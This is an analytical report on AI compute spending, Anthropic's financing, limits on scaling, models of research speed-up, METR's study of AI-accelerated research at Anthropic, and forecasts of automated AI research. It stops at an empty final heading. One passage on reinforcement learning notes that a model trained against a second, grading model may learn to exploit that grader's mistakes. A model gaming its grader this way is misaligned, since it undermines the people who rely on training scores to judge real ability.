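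Anthropic has also agreed to buy far more in the future, but estimates of the total differ widely, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explains. The public filing doesn't give a total. Reuters used an earlier, confidential version and reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. MarketWatch added up the deals in the public version and got $807 billion, which includes spending that depends on conditions.

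Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered everything. At $2 per H100-hour, that would buy 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP a year for all uses, or about 150 times Grok 4's training compute. Newer chips should raise that total.

### Revenue and debt

Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 ran at about $46 billion a year, less than half of that $103 billion. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company has to keep paying for compute.

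A trillion dollars pays for about 26 gigawatts, which then cost roughly $220 billion a year to own and run. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If AI companies in general spent the same share, they would need about $400 billion a year in revenue to support one trillion-dollar year of construction, and another $400 billion to support a second.

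By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning $105 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026). That is about a quarter of the cost of one year's construction, but the two companies don't have to pay for all of it. They used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and much of the rest does other jobs, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see. Their revenue had grown 3.5-fold since January. The construction can pay for itself if growth continues for another year or two, but probably not if demand pauses for long.

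Lenders have been willing to take that risk. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes Anthropic's November 2025 plan to invest $50 billion in computing infrastructure, announced when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A separate company buys the chips with the borrowed money and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Other lenders provided $15.2 billion to construct buildings with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment.

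The chip loans have different interest rates depending on who bears the risk. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. The largest part of that debt, $24 billion, pays 5.75% interest. The $4.5 billion without Broadcom's promise pays 8.5%, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. At 8.5%, interest on the $24 billion would cost $660 million more a year, which would not stop a company from buying a $35 billion computing system.

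Financing may get harder as the sums grow. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they would have to borrow, draw on savings or raise money from shareholders to keep building at the same pace.

### A national project as an upper limit

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out as a national project. They assumed that the government would pool private companies' chips and spend 0.8% of GDP, or about $244 billion, each year for three years. NASA spent the same share of GDP at the peak of the Apollo program, and the Manhattan Project reached half that share.

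Their calculation for a 100-day run is

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

The first 0.8 is the share of the budget that buys hardware. The bracket adds up three years of purchases, with chips providing 30% more compute per dollar each year. An H100 provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar of its price, and 100 days is 8.64 × 10⁶ seconds. Utilization is 40%, and the final 2 reflects that chips run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

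Berg and Ho also extended the trend in Nvidia's sales, which gave the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They say these chips would perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. With the utilization and precision used in the first calculation, the total is 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. This is close to their overall estimate of a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP training run by the end of 2027, which would use about 400 times as much compute as Grok 4's.

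Newer prices give a similar cost. The equivalent of 27 million H100s would be about 20 gigawatts of GB200 servers. At $38 billion a gigawatt, these would cost about $750 billion, close to the three-year budget of $732 billion.

Berg and Ho's power estimate is too low. They conclude that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, and that gas plants already planned for 2027, with a capacity of 8.8 gigawatts, could supply them. But they multiplied the power by the 40% utilization, which assumes that a chip doing 40% of its maximum arithmetic draws 40% of its maximum power. Chips in a training run usually draw most of their full power even while they wait for data. Without that multiplication, the project needs about 18.5 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of those gas plants. The government could still spread the chips over several sites or take power from existing plants, but electricity would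 be a much harder problem than Berg and Ho suggest.

Berg and Ho give other reasons for caution. Large runs require a series of smaller test runs, which take time whatever the budget. A war over Taiwan might prompt such a project but also cut off its chip supply. Purchases this large would also raise prices, which the calculation leaves out.

Even so, the project looks less extreme now than it did in July 2025. The industry's yearly capital expenditure is about four times the $244 billion that Berg and Ho assumed. If OpenAI's compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will rise from 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 27 million at the end of 2027, matching the national project. OpenAI would have to stop most other work for 100 days to use them all on one run, so its training runs will be smaller. A few times 10²⁹ FLOP therefore seems a reasonable upper limit for a single run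 in the next year or two.

### Larger orders take longer

Epoch AI has published arguments both for continued growth and for a slowdown. In 2024, it examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade, when the largest run would reach about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Its *AI in 2030* argues that the trends in compute, investment, chips and energy could all continue to 2030. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, by Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho, argues for a slowdown.

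Their argument starts from lead time, the delay between planning a project and having its result in use. Small amounts of compute are available to rent almost at once, but larger amounts require construction:

| What the buyer has to do | Size of investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
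| Build a very large data center or a power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in investment adds about a year to the lead time. Edelman and Ho expect investors to expand in steps, waiting for the returns from one step before paying for the next. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

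The five-year delay assumes that investors wait to see the results of each step in spending before paying for the next. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is 1.8 orders of magnitude, so the last data center takes only about 1.8 years longer to build than the first. The delay grows to five years because each step starts late and then takes longer than the one before. If investors didn't wait, most of the delay would disappear.

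AI companies and their lenders have so far paid early. Anthropic's lenders committed billions for buildings before construction began, and OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026 instead of increasing it 2.2-fold. Construction can also go faster than the table suggests. xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days and was aiming to bring Colossus 2 to a gigawatt in 12 months, according to Quartz (2026). Edelman and Ho acknowledge such exceptions and say the effect may be smaller than they estimate. But the largest investments are limited by chip factories, which nobody has found a way to build in a few months.

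Because of lead times, today's budgets mostly determine how much compute will be available in 2027 and 2028. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. A company that received $100 billion tomorrow could sign contracts within weeks, but most of the new chips would not be running for at least a year.

### Power, chips, memory and consent

Electricity limits where the largest data centers can go. The power demand of the leading AI supercomputer doubled every year up to March 2025, when Colossus needed about 300 megawatts, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). If the trend continued, the leading supercomputer would need 9 gigawatts by June 2030. Companies have since expanded faster than this trend, and five sites of a gigawatt or more were due to start running in 2026.

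Few countries could host many such sites. Thirty gigawatts would be about 25% of Japan's generating capacity, 50% of France's and 90% of the United Kingdom's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. China and the United States could host more, but developers there too need a grid connection, permits and equipment. Anthropic got its 1.43 gigawatts from five sites, partly because several developers already held the power connections. A company can pay a developer for a site with a power connection, but it can't turn an empty field into one within months. In June 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting data centers and other large users.

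The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, can build. Those machines take 12 to 18 months to deliver. But Epoch AI found that in 2025, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, held back production more than the processors themselves did.

Only three companies make most of this memory. By 2026 it accounted for 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024. An executive at one of the three, Micron, said the gap between supply and demand was the most significant he had seen in 25 years in the industry. Factories that make memory for AI chips also make it for phones and cars, so some of the extra supply for AI would otherwise have gone to other buyers.

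These shortages slow growth but don't stop it. The AI computing capacity that chip designers add each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. Epoch AI's *Publications* reports that the total computing power of Google's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips rose only 65%, and the rest of the gain came from a more powerful design.

Local consent is the hardest of the four to quantify. *FP Week in Review 46*, a newsletter sympathetic to the technology industry, describes deep hostility to AI and data centers in opinion polls and compares it with the public's rejection of nuclear power. Sites with enough power are scarce, so a town's refusal can cause a long delay even if the data center only moves to the next county. Companies are trying to buy some goodwill. Anthropic promised in February 2026 to pay for all the grid upgrades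 its data centers require, although it had not settled how to treat capacity it leases in existing data centers.

### Outbidding other buyers

A single company can avoid most of these delays by taking over compute that already exists. When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, it gained the equivalent of 300,000 H100s without waiting for anyone to build a data center. The world's supply didn't grow, because xAI gave up the same amount. If every company gets more money at once, much of it goes into higher prices, as the 30% rise in rental prices in early 2026 suggests.

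The leading companies still have some room to grow by taking a larger share of the world's AI compute. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the total and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry can build more compute.

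If a dollar buys 30% more compute each year, spending would have to triple annually to keep compute growing fourfold. It would rise from $1 trillion in 2027 to $9 trillion in 2029, in a world economy that now produces a little over $100 trillion a year. Epoch AI thinks this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. If spending instead leveled off, the compute that companies add each year would grow only as fast as chips improved. At 30% a year, that amount would take almost nine years to grow tenfold, compared with about two and a half at the recent pace.

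## Whether money also speeds up AI research

If spending on hardware levels off, most further progress will have to come from better methods, and finding those also costs money. Laboratories pay for researchers, experiments, training data, practice tasks for reinforcement learning and, increasingly, AI agents that do part of the research.

### What a research budget buys

In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with roughly $2 billion going to serving users and $5 billion to research and training. The final training runs of the models it released probably cost less than $1 billion. Most of the rest of the $5 billion went to experiments and to runs that never became products. Creating a new ability can therefore cost several times as much as the final training run.

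Reinforcement learning needs practice environments. An environment for programming might contain a copy of a code base, a task and tests that score the result. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At an assumed $1,000 per task, $1 billion would pay for a million tasks.

Money buys much less training when a person has to score the attempts. Suppose a model attempts each task 64 times during training, and an engineer who costs $150 an hour needs two hours to judge each attempt. Grading then costs $19,200 per task, far more than creating the task. Companies can train a second model to imitate the engineer's judgment, but the first model may learn to exploit the second model's mistakes. This is one reason money improves computer-scored skills faster than it improves the rest of an engineer's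 job.

Companies can buy practice tasks more easily than they can hire skilled researchers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Such an offer can help one company, but it doesn't increase the total number of researchers. AI agents are the only kind of research labor a company can multiply within months, which explains why some OpenAI researchers already use thousands of dollars' worth of them a day.

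### A model of research progress

Economists often describe research with a model developed by Charles I. Jones. Applied to AI, with A again standing for the quality of methods, it is

yearly growth rate of A = δ × R^λ / A^β

R is the research input and δ is a constant. If λ is below 1, doubling the input less than doubles the pace, for example because researchers duplicate each other's work. If β is above zero, progress slows as methods improve, because researchers find the easy ideas first.

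AI research needs both labor, L, and experiment compute, K. A common way to combine them is

R = (½Lᵖ + ½Kᵖ)^(1/p)

Here L and K are multiples of today's amounts. The halves give them equal weight, which is an assumption. The number p determines how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually report this as the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − p). A high σ means more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. When σ is zero, each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, so extra researchers add nothing without more compute.

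| σ | Research input with 10× labor, same compute | With unlimited labor, same compute | With 10× of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | no limit | 10× |
| 1 | 3.2× | no limit | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 10× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 10× |

The speedup fades unless the input keeps growing. Suppose λ and β are both 1, and methods were improving threefold a year because the input was growing steadily. If σ is 2.58, ten times the labor makes research 4.6 times as fast at first. As ideas get harder to find, the pace falls back to threefold a year, and the company ends up with methods 4.6 times as good as they would have been, a lead of about 17 months. The lead is six or seven months if σ is 0.5, and there is no lead if σ is zero.

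The last column matters most to a company with a lot of money. If it can buy labor and compute together, it gains the same amount whatever σ is. The dispute over σ matters when labor grows faster than compute, as it would if AI agents suddenly became good researchers.

Agents also run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Suppose a laboratory uses 5% of its research compute for agents and 95% for experiments. Raising the agents' share to 50% gives it ten times as much labor but cuts experiment compute by almost half. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is 2.58, research input still rises 4.1-fold, but if σ is 0.5, it doesn't rise at all. In that case the laboratory would have to wait for agents that need less compute or for more hardware.

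### Estimates of the bottleneck

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Cheryl Wu and Parker Whitfill, who also worked on the 0.454 elasticity, tried to measure σ. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 and looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A large shift towards compute suggests that compute and staff can easily replace each other. The basic version of their analysis gave a σ of 2.58.

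Their other version measures compute by the number of experiments it can run at the scale of the leading models. If a laboratory's compute and the compute needed for the largest models both grow tenfold, the laboratory can run no more full-size experiments than before. This version gave a σ of about −0.1. A negative value makes no sense in the model, so the result is most naturally read as zero.

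These results correspond to the top and bottom rows of the table. The same history supports opposite conclusions depending on whether useful experiments must get larger as models do. Anson Ho and Whitfill later argued in an Epoch AI newsletter essay that researchers should test the question with experiments. A laboratory could, for example, give similar teams different amounts of compute and compare what they discover.

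Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI, thinks limited compute would not stop an acceleration in its early stages. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he accepts that studies of ordinary industries usually find a σ below 1, but doubts that they apply to a vast workforce of AI systems doing research. Such a workforce could design experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones sooner and choose lines of research that need less compute. Better algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments.

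Davidson's point about better algorithms holds for experiments on models of a fixed ability, which get cheaper every year. It doesn't hold if researchers must test each idea at the scale of the newest model, because companies use efficiency gains to build more capable models rather than to make the largest ones cheaper. DeepSeek's compressed attention is some evidence for his view, since a company with much less hardware than OpenAI produced it. σ is therefore unlikely to be zero for all research, but it may be close to zero for ideas that work only at large scale.

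### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on whether AI labor speeds up research comes from the METR study published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and, according to Zvi, had access to data including benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of algorithmic efficiency, compute figures, staffing data and internal surveys.

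METR estimates, using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, that progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. Its overall judgment also draws on evidence it could not publish. It thinks progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

Compute kept growing, although METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the faster progress after October 2025. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs in the first nine months of 2026 were more than four times those of a year earlier, according to Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı*. Compute contributed to progress both before and after October 2025, so something else must have caused the increase in pace.

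METR's tentative 80% figure for AI's share applies only to the present acceleration, because METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Luisa Rodriguez of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours describes some of the evidence METR could share: the speed-up began at about the time Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, and one Anthropic researcher said promising discoveries came about because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Trying ten ideas also takes ten sets of experiments, so this researcher probably benefited from both labor and compute.

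AI works mostly as an assistant. By August, Claude was doing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work from end to end under human supervision, up from almost none early in the year. METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

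Employees' estimates of their speed are much higher. Infobae reports that in informal polls, some said the newest model made them up to 12 times faster. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's speed is not the same as the whole company's.

METR's Thomas Kwa used the amount of code instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output under every economic model he tried, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree. In a simple model where research depends equally on code and on everything else, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. If AI-written code takes twice as many lines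 to do the same job, output only doubles.

### What outsiders can't check

Because of Anthropic's redactions, readers can see the rise in benchmark scores but not most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. They also can't check METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no sign that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would prevent further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its view of the bottlenecks several times as it learned more and isn't confident in the result.

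Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave the public relying on the judgment of METR's staff for the most important number.

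Anthropic has since moved closer to METR's view. Its safety policy sets a threshold where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. In August the company said progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The announcement therefore adds little independent evidence about how much AI was helping in October.

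### Other explanations for the speed-up

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and is 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models may have been less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

Toby Ord also arrives at 1.4, but for a different reason. Anthropic trained its Mythos model in a much larger run than earlier models, and he argues that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he finds a smaller change in the underlying pace. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that METR based its conclusion mainly on other evidence, and that the benchmark scores were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish.

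The difference between 1.4 and 1.9 is larger than it looks. Assume that compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, that methods had been improving 3.5-fold, and that the capability score rises in step with the logarithm of effective compute. These are industry figures, not Anthropic's own. All the acceleration then has to come from methods:

| Overall progress compared with before | Yearly improvement in methods | Pace of methods research, relative to no AI help |
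|---|---|---|
| 1× | 3.5-fold | not estimated |
| 1.4× (Ord) | about 10-fold | 1.6× |
| 1.9× (METR) | about 42-fold | 2.1× |

The last column assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration in both cases. A 42-fold yearly improvement is near the top of the estimates discussed earlier, while a tenfold one is not unusual. Kwa's result also fits the lower figure somewhat better. If AI multiplied research labor by 2.8 and compute kept to its earlier trend, the research formula gives a speed-up of 1.5 when σ is 0.5 and 1.8 when σ is 2.58. These calculations are too rough to rule out METR's estimate, but they are a reason to take Ord's reading seriously.

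In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), an ongoing thread, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist responded to METR's report with a bigger objection. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models each had one speed-up, after which they improved about twice as fast. OpenAI's came in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's came only in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speed-up, because agents were not good enough then. Perhaps Anthropic simply got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

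The industry data are consistent with this. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best capability scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. If nostalgebraist is right, much of Anthropic's speed-up came from practice tasks and compute for reinforcement learning, both of which a company can buy. METR's finding about total training compute wouldn't contradict this, since a company can move compute from one stage of training to another.

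METR's researchers saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and still concluded that AI was the main cause by October. They agree that other causes mattered in late 2025, so the disagreement is mostly about what has kept the pace up since. OpenAI could provide a test, because its researchers also use agents heavily. If agents are the cause, progress in its models should speed up a second time, which wouldn't necessarily happen if reinforcement learning is the cause.

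All of these measurements cover tasks that are easy to score. Nobody has shown a similar speed-up on the work that agents still do badly, such as designing useful evaluations. METR's figure is best read as strong evidence that Anthropic's progress on scorable tasks got faster, and moderate evidence that AI was the main reason.

### When a feedback loop sustains itself

When better AI speeds up research, it leads to still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues found in September 2026 that such feedback loops were not yet strong enough to keep accelerating progress if a company stopped adding staff and hardware.

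That sounds like the opposite of METR's conclusion, but a loop can double the effect of research without sustaining itself. Suppose that every 10% improvement in a company's AI speeds up its research enough to produce a further 5%. That 5% leads to another 2.5%, and so on. The total is

10% × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 20%

The loop has doubled the original improvement, but it would die out without new staff, compute or ideas from outside. In general, if each improvement produces a further improvement f times as large, the total is 1/(1 − f) times the original. The process continues by itself only when f reaches 1.

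The two findings are therefore compatible. METR measured how fast one company was improving while its compute kept growing, and Cunningham and colleagues asked whether the loop could continue without such outside growth. METR warns that progress may accelerate further, and f could rise as agents take over more of the work. The total is very sensitive to f as f approaches 1. For example, an increase from 0.5 to 0.75 doubles the multiplier from 2 to 4. In the research model above, f is lower when compute is a tight bottleneck, so f also depends on σ.

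Money creates a second feedback loop, because better AI earns revenue that pays for more compute. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. This loop is slower than the one through research, since Anthropic buys its computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead.

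It has also weakened recently. According to Ekonomist's figures, Anthropic's revenue rose 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but 47% in the third. Growing 47% every quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year, slightly more than the growth in the company's compute spending.

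## How more or less spending would change the dates

Because Anthropic's compute is likely to keep growing anyway, extra funding would mainly bring later purchases forward. Suppose a company suddenly gets ten times as much training compute as it had planned to use, and that its training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year. It would have reached the larger amount anyway after

ln 10 / ln 4.5 ≈ 1.5 years

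so the funding brings compute forward by about 18 months.

Programming ability comes forward by less, because methods would also have improved during the wait. If they improve 3.5-fold a year, effective compute grows 4.5 × 3.5 ≈ 16-fold a year, and a tenfold increase is worth

ln 10 / ln 15.75 ≈ 0.84 years

or about ten months. An ability due in December 2029 would arrive in February 2029. The elasticity makes no difference to this answer as long as it is constant, because it affects the one-time gain and the normal yearly gain equally.

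| Training compute compared with the plan | Shift in compute | Shift in ability |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 18 months later | 10 months later |
| 2× | 6 months earlier | 3 months earlier |
| 10× | 18 months earlier | 10 months earlier |
| 100× | 37 months earlier | 20 months earlier |

### When ten months is too high or too low

The calculation assumes that compute keeps growing 4.5-fold a year from the new, higher level. A company that spends several years' budget at once may instead buy nothing more until its old plan would have reached that level. In that case, an ability that needs 20 times today's effective compute arrives about six months early, and one that needs more than about 70 times arrives no earlier than it would have under the old plan.

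Lead times also reduce the gain. If the hardware takes 15 months to arrive, the money can't speed up any ability due before then. An ability due in 20 months comes at most five months sooner, and only abilities due in 25 months or more can get the full ten months. Higher prices matter less. If the purchase raises prices by 30%, the company gets 7.7 times its planned compute instead of ten times, and the gain falls from ten months to nine.

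How fast methods improve is also uncertain. If they improve tenfold a year, ten times the compute shifts the date by only seven months, compared with almost 13 months if they improve twofold a year.

Ten months is too low if the company also gets ten times as much compute for experiments, because it would then find better methods sooner. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, experiment compute is the only input to research on methods. With the growth rates above, their equations imply that methods would eventually be about seven times better than planned, and that the company would reach a given level of ability the full 18 months sooner. Since researchers also matter, the true figure is probably between ten and 18 months for a company that can keep increasing its compute from the higher level.

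Extra money also saves more time when the normal trend is slow. If compute only doubled each year and progress in methods slowed in proportion, ten times the training compute would bring a given level of ability about 22 months sooner.

### If spending slows after 2028

Whitfill and colleagues used their model to estimate what a slowdown would cost. They took OpenAI's own forecast of its compute spending up to 2030, as The Information reported it in September 2025, and assumed that growth would then continue at the 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They converted it into time horizons with one equation:

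future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

Growth here is the logarithmic rate, so if compute growth halves, a horizon that doubled every seven months doubles every 14.

Under this plan, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, a one-month horizon comes seven years later than the trend implies. A one-week horizon at 50% success comes only two years later.

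Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth they need happens after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months for three years and every 21 months after that. A milestone six doublings away then takes 54 months instead of 42, a delay of one year. A milestone nine doublings away takes 117 months instead of 63, a delay of four and a half years. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it needs more doublings to reach a month and would be delayed more.

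The delays are longer if each tenfold increase in compute brings a smaller improvement than the one before. Whitfill and colleagues get a seven-year delay for the one-week horizon when they use the bending curve that fitted their data slightly better.

In their model, only experiment compute improves methods, so AI agents that do research do not speed up progress. This rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps speeding up its own development without more hardware. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is contestable and that their forecast would no longer apply if such a process began.

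An appendix adds human researchers to the model, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the horizon's growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI agents could make research labor grow much faster. If it grew fivefold a year and compute growth halved, the horizon would, by the same equation, still grow at almost 90% of its old pace.

It is too early to test the projection against OpenAI's later spending. The company planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, but the 2025 plan also included rapid growth until about 2028.

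The horizon has moved well ahead of the forecast. Had it doubled every seven months from GPT-5 onward, it would have reached a working week around the beginning of 2028. Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of about that length in November 2026, although on a different mix of tasks. A working month is two more doublings, which would take seven months at the recent pace and 14 at the older one. Either way, AI would reach the 50% milestone before the projected slowdown.

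The date of the 80% milestone is less certain. A working month is 5.4 doublings from the four hours that Claude Mythos Preview managed in early 2026. AI would reach it in late 2027 at the recent pace or around mid-2029 at the older pace, by which time slower spending could already be delaying progress.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model adds the feedback that Whitfill and colleagues leave out. Its inputs include forecasts of compute and human research staff. Effective compute determines the share of coding that AI can do, and the AI's work adds to research labor. Labor and experiment compute together produce better methods, which raise effective compute again. Lifland told Kwa that the model treats labor and compute as slight complements, so unlimited compute with a fixed staff can't produce unlimited progress. In the previous section's terms, σ is about 0.87.

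The project's forecasts for the automated coder moved earlier during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026) reports that Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed the method but moved the dates only slightly earlier.

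The August method relies mainly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. In its simplest form, the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. These give a wait of 5 × log₂ 19 ≈ 21 months, which puts the automated coder at about May 2028.

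The result depends on today's uplift, which nobody has measured well. Anthropic's employees gave an average estimate of 4 in an April survey, and an uplift that high would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. An uplift of 1.2 would move the date to about May 2029.

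The AI Futures Project also made forecasts from time horizons and from the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The methods are not fully independent, because the same people chose the parameters and each method uses the same forecasts of compute and staff. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters, but admits that it may have been biased towards its existing views.

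Compute matters most for the later dates. The AI Futures Project assumes that growth in compute and staff will slow over time, which spreads out the later part of its forecast. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If there is no automated coder by January 2030, much of the fast growth in hardware will already be over. The group had not updated its compute forecast since December 2025, and Halstead has since raised his expectations for capital expenditure.

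### The November 2026 revision

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, five days after METR's study of Anthropic. They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

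This is a harder target than the automated coder because it includes choosing what to research. An AI that could replace the researchers could presumably also write their code, so the new forecast implies an automated coder by 2027.

The forecasters calculate from METR's figures that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November 2026. They tried several ways of extending the new data:

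| Method | Date of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in uplift for each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Growth in employees' own estimates of their uplift | Mid-2028 |

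The February date has the weakest support, because it comes from a small and unusual part of the model's simulations. It also moves later when the forecasters require the simulations to match a May speed-up of only 1.2. They published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not determine why their earlier model had been wrong.

The other methods depend less on that model, but most of them extend a trend from a single company. Much of the data behind METR's number is also secret. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra's view that the debate most needs "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence". Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

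If the new forecast is right, extra money will have little effect on the date unless it buys compute that is already running, because most newly ordered chips would arrive too late. Spending cuts could take effect sooner, because a company can stop experiments on the chips it already has.

### A model with eight parameters

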